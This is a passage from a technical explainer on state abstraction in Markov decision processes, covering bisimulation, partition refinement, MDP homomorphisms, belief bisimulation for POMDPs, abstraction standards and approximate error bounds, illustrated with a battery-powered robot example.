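Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ(s′) = Σ P(B | s, a) · vₙ(B).

For two states in the same block, the second condition of bisimulation makes the right-hand side equal, and the first makes r(s, a) equal. Each action therefore has the same value in both states. The best action does too, so Vₙ₊₁ is also the same throughout each block.

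The result holds for every finite number of steps, and discounting extends it to an unlimited number. If every reward has absolute value at most M, stopping after n steps changes the value of a state by at most γⁿ · M/(1 − γ), which shrinks to zero as n grows. So all states in a block have the same V∗.

The proof works action by action, so states in the same block have the same Q∗ for each action and the same best actions. An agent can treat each block as a single state, solve the smaller MDP, and use the resulting policy in the original with no loss of value. The same induction, without the maximum, shows that states in a block have equal value under any policy that chooses its action from the block alone.

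Two states can have the same value, and even the same best action, without being bisimilar, because bisimulation also compares what happens after bad actions. An agent that will never take those actions may need only a weaker standard.

### Partition refinement

Many groupings can be bisimulations for the same MDP. Putting every state in a block of its own always works, but it is no use as a summary. The most useful one has the fewest blocks, and Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave a procedure for finding it:

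1. Put two states in the same block if they earn the same reward for every action.
2. Choose a block, an action and a target block, and compare the probabilities with which the states in the first block reach the target.
3. If the probabilities differ, split the first block so that only states with equal probabilities stay together.
4. Repeat until no block needs splitting.

The procedure has to stop, because each split adds a block and there cannot be more blocks than states. *Endpoint Sufficiency Behavioral Quotients* (2026) notes that the number of rounds with a split is at most the number of states minus the number of starting blocks. When the procedure stops, all states in the same block have the same chance of reaching each block, so the result is a bisimulation.

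The resulting partition is also the coarsest bisimulation, because the procedure never separates states that any bisimulation groups together. At the start, it separates only states with different rewards, which no bisimulation groups together. Suppose that, so far, the procedure has not separated any states that a given bisimulation groups together. Each current block is then a union of that bisimulation's blocks. Two states that the bisimulation groups together have the same chance of reaching each of its blocks, and therefore the same chance of reaching any union of them, so the next split will not separate them either.

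The result depends on the starting blocks. Suppose a designer includes both the robot's colour and its location in f, although the reward depends only on location. If refinement starts from the reward, it can drop the colour. If it starts from the blocks of f, it has to keep the colour, because it can only split blocks, not merge them.

### Solving the robot example

For the robot, refinement starts with the two reward blocks, Home and Away. Go can bring the robot Home only if its battery is charged, so the Away block splits into one block where the battery is charged and one where it isn't.

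No further splits are necessary. All five charged Away states reach Home with probability 0.9 under Go and stay put under Charge. All five empty Away states stay put under Go and become charged under Charge. Every Home state leads to Home. The 20 states therefore form 3 blocks, and with a thousand colours, the 4,000 states would still form only 3 blocks.

| Block | Number of states | Go leads to | Charge leads to | Value | Best action |
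|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 10 | Home | Home | 10 | Either |
| Away, charged | 5 | Home with probability 0.9; otherwise Away, charged | Away, charged | 8.90 | Go |
| Away, empty | 5 | Away, empty | Away, charged | 8.01 | Charge |

The values follow from the Bellman equation. At Home, the robot earns 1 at every step, so V(Home) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With a charged battery it should press Go, so

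V(Away, charged) = 0.9 · [0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · V(Away, charged)],

which gives 8.1/0.91 ≈ 8.90. With an empty battery it should charge first, which takes one step, so V(Away, empty) = 0.9 · 8.90 ≈ 8.01. Charging a full battery would waste a step and reduce 8.90 to 8.01. Pressing Go with an empty battery would also waste a step, and reduce 8.01 to 7.21.

The battery matters only while the robot is Away. Once the robot is Home, it never leaves, so refinement keeps the charged and empty Home states together. A designer who added "battery" to the summary would get four blocks instead of three.

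If the robot sees only "Away" and has no memory, it has to follow the same rule in both Away blocks. If it always presses the same button, it never gets home when it starts with an empty battery. If it picks each action half the time, its expected value is about 8.02 when it starts with a charged battery and 6.56 when it starts with an empty one. Choosing the best possible odds raises the empty-battery figure by less than 0.01.

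Memory can make up for some of the missing detail. A robot that sees only its location but can count its steps could press Charge once and then Go until it gets home. It can then expect 8.01 whether it starts empty or charged. This is the best possible from an empty start, but 0.89 below the best possible from a charged start, because the robot spends a step on charging that it didn't need.

Dean and Givan's example has the same structure. Their state has three on/off variables, A, B and C, and the reward is 1 whenever A is on. The chance that A comes on depends on B, and C affects neither A nor B. Refinement reduces the eight states to three blocks: A on, A off with B on, and A off with B off.

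### What refinement costs

If someone can list every state and transition, refinement is fast. In 2003, Derisavi, Hermanns and Sanders found a complicated method for lumping a Markov chain with n states and m transitions in time proportional to m log n. Valmari and Franceschinis found a simpler one in *Simple O(m log n) time Markov chain lumping* (2010). For a chain with a million states and ten million transitions, this means about 200 million basic operations, up to a constant factor, which is easy for a computer. *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2018) gives similar running times for systems that have actions as well as probabilities.

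The method can't be made much faster as long as it works by splitting blocks. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) proves that any such method needs about (m + n) log n operations in the worst case, even for systems without probabilities. A faster method exists for systems with only one action, but it uses a completely different technique.

The harder problem is that there may be far too many states to list. A factored model describes the state with variables, such as the robot's location, battery and colour, and gives rules for how each variable changes. A hundred on/off variables make about 10³⁰ states, although the rules may fit on a page. Refinement on a factored model therefore has to describe each block with a formula, such as "A is off and B is on". Dean and Givan proved that finding the coarsest grouping in this form is NP-hard, meaning that no known method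 solves every case in a reasonable time, even when the answer is short. The hard step is keeping the formulas as simple as possible. Without it, the procedure can run in time polynomial in the size of its output, but the output may be much longer than necessary.

Even checking a proposed grouping is hard. *The complexity of model aggregation* (2000) proves that this problem is complete for coNP^PP, a class that contains all of NP and probably much more. The check has to cover every pair of states in a block and, for each pair, add up probabilities over a huge number of possible next states. The paper concludes that the approach is unlikely to be practical without further assumptions about the model or the kinds of grouping allowed.

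Dean and Givan avoid this problem by splitting blocks more than necessary. The extra splits make the reduced model larger, but its solution is still optimal in the original. For example, a program can keep or drop whole variables, which is much easier than finding the best formula for each block. For the robot, this means keeping location and battery and dropping colour, which gives four blocks instead of three. Several planning methods that other researchers had developed separately turned out to be forms of refinement with extra splits. For very large models, *Symbolic Partition Refinement with Automatic Balancing of Time and Space* (Wimmer, Derisavi and Hermanns, 2010) describes algorithms that work on a compact symbolic description and produce a moderately sized list of states.

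A more basic limitation is that realistic models may have few states to merge. Storm, a program engineers use to check the reliability of probabilistic systems, can merge bisimilar states before it starts checking. But *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) argues that bisimulation is often too strong a requirement for realistic Markov chains, and no two states in its first example are bisimilar.

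If red paint is slightly heavier and lowers the robot's chance of getting home from 0.9 to 0.8999, refinement has to separate the red robots from the others. The test is exact, so it requires this split even though ignoring the difference would make the agent's decisions almost no worse.

Transition probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly, so programs that learn them have to treat nearly equal probabilities as equal. *Action Conditioned Bisimulation For GUI Agent Memory* (2026) applies this to an AI agent that operates websites by clicking. It groups screens by what happened after each click in the agent's logs, allowing for small differences. In one test, the agent had to find a link hidden under one of three tabs. The three screens differed only in a highlight and a paragraph of filler text, so grouping them by appearance would merge them, even though the same clicks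 had different effects on each. A standard agent switched back and forth between two of the tabs for all eight steps. The agent with the grouping made the same mistake for five steps, then used its record of failures to try something else.

### States that match under different names

Bisimulation compares each action in one state with the action of the same name in another. It can therefore treat two states as different when they differ only in which action has which effect.

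*Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ravindran and Barto, 2001) gives the example of a square grid with a goal in the north-east corner. The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal through the goal, so going east from a cell on one side is equivalent to going north from its mirror image. Bisimulation can't merge the two cells because going east has different results in each. Matching east in one cell with north in the other allows the agent to merge them, which reduces a three-by-three grid from nine states to six.

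Their general tool is an MDP homomorphism, which maps both states and actions to a smaller MDP. Write f(s) for the state that represents s in the smaller MDP, and ρₛ(a) for the role that action a plays in state s. The map is a homomorphism if, for every state s, action a and block B,

r(s, a) = r′(f(s), ρₛ(a))

P(B | s, a) = P′(B | f(s), ρₛ(a)),

where r′ and P′ are the rewards and probabilities of the smaller MDP. If every action keeps its own name as its role, these are the conditions for bisimulation. The same proof by induction shows that Q∗(s, a) equals the optimal value of the role ρₛ(a) in f(s).

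To use a policy from the smaller MDP, the agent translates each role back into an action. If several actions play the same role in a state, Ravindran and Barto divide that role's probability equally among them. For example, east and north play the same role in a cell on the grid's diagonal, so the agent can choose either.

A summary that relies on this translation can be enough for planning but not, by itself, for acting. Suppose the robot's two buttons are labelled left and right. On three of its five colours, left means Go and right means Charge, and on the other two the buttons are reversed. Refinement now separates the two kinds of wiring while the robot is Away, which makes five blocks. A homomorphism matches left on one kind with right on the other, which brings the number of blocks back to three. The robot can make a plan such as "charge, then go" using only the three blocks, but to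 carry it out, it has to check its colour and use the translation to know which button to press.

In 2025, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a different kind of compression. Their abstract states are not blocks but probability distributions over low-level states. Write ν(s | u) for the probability that abstract state u gives to low-level state s. If the abstract model satisfies their conditions, the value of u under any policy is the average value of the low-level states it covers:

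V(u) = Σ ν(s | u) · V^π(s), summed over all states s.

Their main condition is that, for each action in each low-level state, the probability distribution over next states must be a sum of multiples, positive or negative, of the abstract states' distributions. In their example, every action leads to one of two distributions or to an even mixture of both. Two abstract states are then enough, whereas by their count a homomorphism would need at least three, because it treats the mixture as a third kind of behaviour.

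Zhao and colleagues describe their condition as strictly weaker than the one for a homomorphism, but the robot is a counterexample. Each of its 20 states is the certain result of some action. For example, a blue robot that is Away with an empty battery stays in exactly that state when it presses Go. Their method has to reproduce the full distribution of next states, including the colour, and reproducing 20 distributions that each put all their probability on a different state takes at least 20 abstract states. Their condition thus allows no compression of the robot's states, while an ordinary bisimulation gets down to 3 blocks because it only has to reproduce the chance of reaching each block. Each method can therefore compress some problems that the other can't.

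The agent in this algorithm also still needs the full low-level state to choose its actions. The smaller model makes it faster to calculate how good a policy is, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states with the standard method. This is useful for solving a large MDP, but it does not show that an agent could act on the summary alone.

### When the state is hidden

So far the agent has been able to see the state, or at least the block it is in. When it can't, it has to work from a belief, which gives a probability b(s) to each possible state. After taking action a and making observation o, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

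b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s), summed over all states s,

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A problem of this kind is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP.

*Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning* (2020) credits Åström (1965) with observing that a POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP if beliefs replace states. The belief contains everything in the agent's history that could help it predict the future. The expected reward for a belief is the average over the states it covers, and each action leads to new beliefs with known probabilities. The test for bisimulation therefore applies to beliefs just as it does to states. However, there are infinitely many beliefs, so refinement may never finish.

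A belief about f may not be enough for the agent to decide what to do, even though f is all it values. Suppose the robot can see its location but not its battery. While it is Away, it is certain about f, but it still needs q, the probability that its battery is charged, to decide what to do.

Charging is worth 8.01 whatever q is, because it always leaves the battery full. If the robot plans to charge after a failed attempt, pressing Go is worth about 7.21 + 1.61q. With q = 0.9, Go is worth 8.66, so the robot should press it. With q = 0.1, Go is worth 7.37, so the robot should charge. The two options are equally good when q is just under one half. Two robots can therefore hold the same belief about f with complete certainty and still need to choose different actions.

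Beliefs about the three blocks from refinement are enough in this case, because the robot can update them without knowing anything else. For blocks in general, the update is

b′(B′) ∝ P(o | B′, a) · Σ P(B′ | B, a) · b(B), summed over all blocks B.

But this formula works only if a given observation has the same probability in every state in a block. Otherwise, P(o | B′, a) has no single value. Suppose the robot gets a battery gauge that reads correctly on robots of most colours but backwards on red robots. Colour still has no effect on rewards or movement, so refinement leaves it out. But a reading of "full" means an empty battery on a red robot, so a robot that doesn't keep track of its colour can't interpret its gauge.

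Castro and colleagues give two definitions of how much two beliefs must have in common to count as equivalent. Under both, the beliefs must give the same rewards and the same probability to each observation. Weak belief bisimulation also requires the same chance of reaching each group of equivalent beliefs. Strong belief bisimulation requires the two updated beliefs to be equivalent after each observation.

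For example, suppose an agent hears a high or low tone and then sees a red or green light, neither of which affects its reward. Under one belief, red follows a high tone and green follows a low tone, while under the other the pairing is reversed. Each tone has the same probability under both beliefs, and so does each light. The beliefs are weakly bisimilar but not strongly, because they pair the tones with different lights. The weak definition is enough for an agent that only has to maximize reward, since it includes both conditions of ordinary bisimulation for the MDP of beliefs, but an agent that also has to predict its observations needs the strong one.

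Requiring every observation to match can fill a summary with irrelevant detail. In a doctoral thesis on extending homomorphisms to POMDPs, Wolfe gives the example of a soccer-playing robot. The robot has to estimate the positions of players it can't see, but it can ignore the spectators, even though it can see them moving around. Standard methods were based on the assumption that a useful summary had to include everything the robot could sense, so they would have included the spectators too.

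## Choosing what the summary has to preserve

Because bisimulation takes bad actions into account, it can keep details that an agent doesn't need to choose well. Suppose the robot gets a penalty whenever it presses Charge while Away with a full battery, and the penalty is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the robot's colour. A robot that acts well never incurs this penalty, but bisimulation now has to separate the charged Away robots by colour. It then has to separate the empty ones too, because charging takes each of them to a charged state of its own colour. This increases the number of blocks from 3 to 11.

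In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared the kinds of summary that earlier researchers had proposed, and defined five standards. Each standard is a condition on what all the states in a block must share. From strictest to loosest, the states must share:

- the one-step model, meaning the rewards and probabilities that bisimulation compares
- the Q-values of all policies, for every action
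- the optimal Q-values, Q∗(s, a), for every action
- the best action and its value
- the best action alone

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* explains that a summary that meets one standard also meets all the looser ones. This is true only if "all policies" means policies that choose actions using the summary alone. Otherwise, a policy that pressed Go for red robots and Charge for blue ones would give red and blue robots different values even if colour affected nothing else.

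*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates the theorems about what an agent can safely do with each kind of summary. The table lists these results and the smallest number of blocks each standard allows for the robot with the penalty. Q-learning, in the last column, is a common way to learn Q-values from experience.

| What the states in a block share | Blocks for the robot | Planning on the summary | Q-learning on the summary |
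|---|---|---|---|
| One-step model | 11 | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q-values of all policies | 11 | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal Q-values | 7 | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Best action and its value | 3 | Optimal | May not converge, but the action it rates highest is optimal |
| Best action alone | 2 | Can fail | Can settle on a bad policy |

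If the summary has to preserve only the optimal Q-values, the empty robots can share a block again, because each will charge once and then press Go, whatever its colour. The charged robots still need five blocks, because the penalty changes the Q-value of Charge. If the summary preserves only the best action and its value, the penalty no longer matters and the original three blocks are enough. If it preserves only the best action, without its value, two blocks are enough, because both buttons are best actions at Home, so Home can join either of the other blocks.

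### Why planning works until the values differ

To plan on a summary, an agent needs a small model with one reward and one set of transition probabilities for each block and action. If the states in a block differ, the planner has to average them, giving each state s some weight w(s). Averaging the Bellman equation over a block B gives

Σ w(s) · Q∗(s, a) = r̄(B, a) + γ · Σ P̄(B′ | B, a) · V∗(B′).

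The first sum runs over the states in B and the second over all blocks. The bars mark averages, and V∗(B′) is the value that all the states in B′ share.

Suppose the states in each block share a best action and its value. For that action, the left-hand side equals V∗(B). For any other action, it is at most V∗(B), because it averages values that are each at most V∗(B). The true values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation of the small model. That equation has only one solution, so a planner that solves the small model finds the true values. The planner also avoids any action that is suboptimal in at least one state of the block, since the average for that action is below V∗(B). These results hold for any weights, as long as every state's weight is positive.

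If the states in B′ have different values, there is no single V∗(B′) to put into the equation. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a small example of the problem this causes. In a version of it, a courier can take a fast or slow road to market. The fast road gives a reward of 1 and leads to the southern market, where selling the goods gives a reward of 1 and bartering gives 0. The slow road gives no reward and leads to the northern market, where selling and bartering both give 3. Without discounting, the slow road is worth 3 and the fast road is worth 2.

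Selling is a best action at both markets, so a summary that has to preserve only the best action can merge them into "at a market". A planner gives this merged state a single value, v. The slow road then seems to be worth 0 + v and the fast road 1 + v, so the fast road looks better by 1 whatever v is. The courier therefore takes the fast road to the wrong market, though it still sells when it gets there.

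The same thing can happen to the robot. Charge is an optimal action both at Home and when the robot is Away with an empty battery, so a two-block summary can put these two states in the same block. Suppose the planner weights them equally. The block then appears to give a reward of 0.5 per step, and staying in it by pressing Go forever seems to be worth 5. Pressing Charge seems to be worth only about 4.75, because it might move the robot out of the block. So a robot that is Away with an empty battery keeps pressing Go and never gets home.

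In both cases, some optimal policy uses only the summary. For the robot, that policy is to press Charge in the merged block and Go in the other. The planner misses it because it relies on a single value for a block whose states have different values. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which looks for a good policy directly, may still work with such a summary.

### The Color and Counter grid

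Walsh and colleagues use a grid world with four variables to show how much the choice of standard can matter. X and Y give the agent's position, and Color and Counter each take d possible values. The agent can press CounterUp anywhere, which raises Counter by one and carries a penalty of 1. It can also press ColorUp, which raises Color by one and carries a penalty of one more than the current Color. Color and Counter return to 0 after reaching d − 1. Neither button moves the agent.

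They report which variables three of the standards keep:

| What the summary preserves | Variables it keeps | Growth in the number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (no summary) | X, Y, Color, Counter | d² |
| Optimal Q-values | X, Y, Color | d |
| Best action and its value | X, Y | none |
| Best action alone | X | none |

The summary can drop Counter, as bisimulation would, because Counter changes no reward and no other variable. It has to keep Color if it preserves the Q-value of every action, since the penalty for ColorUp depends on it. But ColorUp is never worth pressing, so Color doesn't affect the best action or its value. With d = 100, the full description has 10,000 states for every position in the grid. A summary that preserves the optimal Q-values has 100, and one that preserves only the best action and its value has 1.

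The smallest summary keeps only X, because the agent can choose its best action without knowing Y. But two positions with the same X can differ in value, as the two markets do. When Walsh and colleagues planned in a new grid using only X, their policy was suboptimal. The smallest summary with a guarantee kept both X and Y.

The three looser standards refer to optimal values or optimal actions, so checking them normally means solving the problem first, after which the agent has less need of a summary. Walsh and colleagues instead solve a sample of similar problems, list the variables that mattered in any of them, and use the list to shrink a new problem. They call the discovery times "admittedly daunting". The approach can also fail if the sample is small or the new problem is unusual, because the list may omit a variable that matters in the new problem.

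### Learning from experience

A planner has a model to average, but a learner has only its own experience. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of the Q-value of each action. If it sees only summaries, it has one estimate for each pair of a block z and an action a. After taking a in z, receiving reward r and arriving in block z′, it updates the estimate:

Q(z, a) ← Q(z, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) − Q(z, a) ].

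The step size α sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest result.

If the states in each block have the same optimal Q-values, the agent's Q-value estimates converge to those values. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) states the conditions for convergence: the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. The paper uses this theorem to justify a summary for a robot that handles objects.

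If the states share only the best action and its value, the estimates for other actions may never converge. In the grid world, an agent that ignores Color may receive a penalty of 1 for ColorUp on one occasion and 5 on another. Its estimate for ColorUp depends on which colours it has met recently, so the estimate can keep changing if the agent keeps changing how it explores. These changes don't harm the agent's choices, because ColorUp is worse than the best action at every colour and therefore also worse on any average over colours. If the agent explores in a fixed way, the estimates do converge.

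If the states have only their best action in common, learning can go wrong in the same way as planning. A courier who learns a single value for "at a market" will learn to take the fast road.

### Testing whether a variable matters

Jong and Stone wanted an agent to discover which variables it could ignore. They call a variable policy irrelevant in some situation if one action is best for every value of that variable, with the other variables held fixed. In the courier example, which market the courier has reached is policy irrelevant. Their definition applies the loosest of the five standards to whole variables.

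An agent that knows the model can run the test by solving the problem, listing all the best actions in each state, and checking whether the lists for the variable's different values share an action.

Learned values make this harder, because Q-learning tends to find only one of the best actions when there are several. In one run on Jong and Stone's example, it estimated values of 3.00 and 2.60 for two actions that both had a true value of 3. Taking these estimates literally would make one action look worse than the other and an irrelevant variable look relevant.

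They therefore ran Q-learning 25 times and used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one set of paired numbers tends to be larger than the other. For each candidate action, the agent finds the strongest evidence that another action is better for some value of the variable. If this evidence is strong for every candidate (a score below 0.05), the agent treats the variable as relevant. In the example, the irrelevant variable scored 0.731 and 0.367, and the relevant one scored 0.001 or less.

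This test treats a variable as irrelevant until there is evidence that it matters, so too little data can make an agent ignore something it needs. Jong and Stone saw a wide gap between the two kinds of score in their examples, but a variable with a small effect would be harder to detect. Their second test uses less experience but more computing. It estimates from one run how likely different models of the world are, samples models according to those probabilities, solves each one, and counts how often each action is best.

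Testing variables one at a time can also mislead. If the state includes two copies of an important variable, the agent can safely drop either copy if it keeps the other, but it can't safely drop both. So before dropping several variables, an agent has to test them together.

Their larger experiment used the 500-state Taxi problem, in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger from one of four landmarks and drives them to another. The method found that the passenger's destination doesn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi. It also produced a rule that was too general. With a passenger aboard in the rightmost column, the rule ignored the taxi's row, because going left is usually best there. But going left is wrong if the passenger's destination is the landmark in the top right corner.

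To guard against such mistakes, Jong and Stone put each summary inside an option, a routine that the agent can start like any other action and that runs for several steps. While the option runs, the agent ignores the variables that seem irrelevant. When it stops, the agent credits it according to the value of the full state reached, and so no longer treats final states with different values as the same. The agent also keeps its ordinary actions and the full description, so it can learn to avoid an option wherever its summary is unsafe. On ten-by-ten versions of the problem, agents with these options learned an optimal policy much faster than agents without them, even though they had more values to estimate.

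### A good summary can have unpredictable dynamics

Two states can have the same optimal Q-values but different probabilities of leading to each block, so a summary that merges them may not be Markov. Hutter (2014) proved in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that an agent can still use such a summary to choose optimally.

His example has four raw states, which a summary reduces to two. The agent's actions have no effect. With γ = 0.9, the numbers are:

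| Raw state | Summary | Reward | Probability that the next summary is 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.24 | ½ | 4.74 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.74 |
| 01 | 1 | 0.76 | ½ | 5.26 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.26 |

State 00 pays more than state 10, but is less likely to lead to the better block. The two differences cancel exactly:

00: 0.24 + 0.9 · (½ · 4.74 + ½ · 5.26) ≈ 4.74

10: 0 + 0.9 · 5.26 ≈ 4.74.

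States 01 and 11 balance in the same way. In general, the values are γ/(1 − γ²) for summary 0 and 1/(1 − γ²) for summary 1. Bisimulation would keep all four states apart because their rewards differ. But a planner can average the states in each block with any weights and still get the right values, by the same argument as before. Actions have no effect, so all policies give these values. The example therefore also shows that preserving the Q-values of all policies is a looser requirement than preserving the one-step model.

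Hutter's theorem covers much more than MDPs. He assumes only that an agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards, and the summary is a function of the entire history. No history ever repeats, so the agent can't estimate what follows each one by counting, but it can count how often each summary and action lead to each next summary and reward. Under fairly weak conditions, these frequencies converge to a small MDP. If histories with the same summary have the same optimal Q-values, solving that MDP gives an optimal policy for the original problem. Hutter suggests this may explain why methods designed for MDPs often work outside them. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends the result to summaries that merge actions as well as states.

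The theorem also allows for small differences. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the optimal Q-values within a block differ by at most ε. The error bound then follows in three steps:

1. Averaging within a block adds an error of at most ε at each step. Over all future steps, these add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) in each estimated Q-value.
2. The agent compares actions using these estimates, so the action it chooses can be worse than the best one by up to twice that, 2ε/(1 − γ).
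3. It can make such a mistake at every step, so its total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, the bound is 200ε, and the highest possible return is 10. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, the Q-values within each block must agree to within 0.005. (Other kinds of approximate summary have bounds of their own.)

The bound has a surprising consequence. An agent could group histories by their optimal Q-values, rounded to a fine grid, and the number of groups would depend on the number of actions but not on the size of the world. For a total loss of at most ε′, the number of groups is at most

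(3 / (ε′ · (1 − γ)³)) raised to the power of the number of actions.

With γ = 0.9, two actions and an allowed loss of 1, this comes to 9 million groups for any environment. With ten actions it is about 6 × 10³⁴, far too many to be useful. An agent would also need the optimal Q-values to form the groups, and with those it would already know what to do. Hutter answers that the result is useful to a learner that searches through many possible summaries, because the learner need not reject a summary for failing to be Markov.

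Such a learner can't reject bad summaries by checking whether the small model's values satisfy the Bellman equation, because they always do, even if the summary merges everything into one state. Hutter suggests comparing a summary with a finer one instead. If splitting the blocks changes neither the Q-values nor the best actions, the learner can keep the coarser summary.

He also considered grouping histories that share a best action and have nearly equal values, without requiring the Q-values of other actions to match. If the values are exactly equal, the small model again gives an optimal policy. If they are only nearly equal, he could bound the error in the small model's values but not the loss from following its policy. He left open whether that loss can be bounded. If it can, the number of groups would need to grow only in proportion to the number of actions.

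If the values are far apart, an action can look worse than another even though it is better in every state. In Hutter's counterexample, an agent that cares only about its next reward can be in a poor state or a rich one. Action α gives a reward of 1/6 in the poor state and 1 in the rich one, while β gives 0 and 1/2. But α always leads to the poor state, and β leads to each state half the time. An agent that always takes α therefore receives 1/6 on average, and one that always takes β receives 1/4. If the summary merges the two states, a planner that uses these averages will choose β, although α gives a higher reward in both states.

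### Which standard to use

Bisimulation is the natural choice for planning with a known model if nobody has solved the problem yet, because a program can find it from rewards and transition probabilities alone. If solutions to similar problems are available, a designer can use them to look for a summary that preserves the best action and its value. Of the five standards, this is the loosest one that guarantees an optimal plan.

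If an agent learns from experience, its summary should preserve the optimal Q-values of every action, so that its estimates converge even while it changes how it explores. A summary that preserves only the best action and its value is smaller and still leads to optimal choices, but some estimates may keep changing. Preserving the best action without its value is safe only with some protection, such as Jong and Stone's options.

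Judging a policy from recorded data is a different task, since the policy may be far from optimal. For example, a hospital may want to use records of patients treated under an old rule to predict how a new rule would perform. This is called off-policy evaluation. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deeply-Abstracted States* (Hao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a summary can help because two policies that lead through different detailed states may follow similar paths once irrelevant detail is removed. The old records are then more informative about the new policy.

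A summary used to evaluate a policy should preserve that policy's values, which may depend on details that an optimal agent could ignore. In the grid world, X and Y are enough to find the best policy, but not to predict the return of a policy that begins by pressing ColorUp, because the penalty depends on Color. Another of Hutter's theorems shows that if the policy takes the same action throughout each block and its value varies by at most ε within a block, the small model's estimate of that value is off by at most ε/(1 − γ).

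Some evaluation methods, such as importance sampling, reweight the recorded rewards instead of estimating values. The weights come from the ratio of each recorded action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. A summary that preserves these ratios leaves the calculation unchanged. Suppose the old policy gave a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, the new policy gives it to everyone, and blood pressure has no effect on how patients fare. A method that estimates values can ignore blood pressure, but the ratios depend on it, so a summary that preserves them has to include it.

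The simplest version of importance sampling multiplies the ratios over all the steps so far, and Hao and colleagues note that the variance of its estimates tends to grow exponentially with the number of steps. Their method compresses the state repeatedly. They require the policy under evaluation to depend only on the summary, and the summary to be Markov in the recorded data. This stronger condition than Hutter's lets them analyse several evaluation methods together, and they show that repeated compression can reduce the error of the estimates.

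## Measuring what an imperfect summary costs

The tests so far mostly require exact equality, so a tiny difference can keep two states from being grouped. Red paint that lowered the robot's chance of getting home by 0.0001 was enough to put the red robots in a separate block. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) gives the example of a randomly generated MDP with 100 states. No two of its states have the same optimal Q-values, so exact grouping doesn't reduce the number of states.

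The usual remedy is to choose a tolerance ε, group states that differ by at most ε into blocks, and work out how much value the agent can lose. The agent solves the small model, then applies the solution for each block to every state in it. The abstraction error is the difference between the value of the resulting policy and the best achievable value.

### Bounds on the lost value

Abel and colleagues assume finitely many states, rewards between 0 and 1, and a small model that averages the states in each block with any fixed weights. If, for every action, the optimal Q-values within each block differ by at most ε, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². Hutter proved the same bound for histories.

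They also consider blocks whose states have similar rewards and similar probabilities of reaching each block, again to within ε. With n low-level states, their bound on the loss is

2ε · (1 + γ(n − 1)) / (1 − γ)³.

The number of states appears because the probability of reaching each block can be off by ε, and these errors add up. One step in the proof treats the states in a target block as equally valuable, although they are only similar. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) contains a full proof, the first as far as its authors knew, and a smaller bound. With m blocks, this bound is

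2ε · (1 + γ(m − 1)) / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10, so a bound of 10 or more gives no information. The table shows when each bound reaches 10 for the robot's 20 states and 3 blocks.

| What is similar within a block | Bound at γ = 0.9 | Uninformative from |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Q-values | 200ε | ε = 0.05 |
| Rewards and transitions, original bound | 36,200ε | ε ≈ 0.0003 |
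| Rewards and transitions, later bound | 560ε | ε ≈ 0.018 |

For the red paint, ε is 0.0001. The original bound allows a loss of up to 3.62, and the later one allows up to 0.056. The true loss is zero, because charging when empty and then pressing Go is still the best policy for every colour.

With a longer horizon, the bound for Q-values becomes uninformative at a smaller ε. The threshold is (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 at γ = 0.99, where values can be as high as 100.

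Abel and colleagues also tried grouping states by the proportions between their Q-values. This could merge states that differ in scale, such as one where two actions are worth 1 and 2 and another where they are worth 2 and 4. But their bound also assumes that the states' total Q-values differ by at most a constant times ε. When ε is zero, the totals must be equal, so the bound doesn't cover this example.

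### Compression and error in practice

Abel and colleagues tested grouping by Q-values on five small problems with γ = 0.95. They solved each problem first, then grouped states greedily in a random order.

- In Upworld, a grid with 10 rows and 4 columns, the agent earns a reward only at the top. All cells in a row have the same Q-values, so 40 states reduce to 10 with no loss. A wider grid would still reduce to 10.
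- In a chain of 10 states, raising ε reduced the number of states without any loss. In a grid with hidden mines, the loss was very small.
- In Taxi, little changed until ε reached about 0.02. There was some compression without loss up to 0.025, and beyond that the agent's performance fell sharply.
- In the random MDP, the number of states and the value of the policy both declined smoothly as ε rose.

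They attribute the contrast between the last two problems to Taxi's single goal. An agent missing one fact it needs to deliver the passenger earns nothing, whereas a random MDP has many nearly optimal policies.

The theorem doesn't explain most of this success. At γ = 0.95 the bound is 800ε and the highest possible return is 20, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.025. Some of the illustrated groupings use ε = 0.5, for which the bound is 400.

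### Why the bounds are loose

The bounds have to cover the worst case, in which every error pushes the agent towards a worse action and the agent repeats the mistake at every step. In most problems, some errors cancel and many don't change which action looks best.

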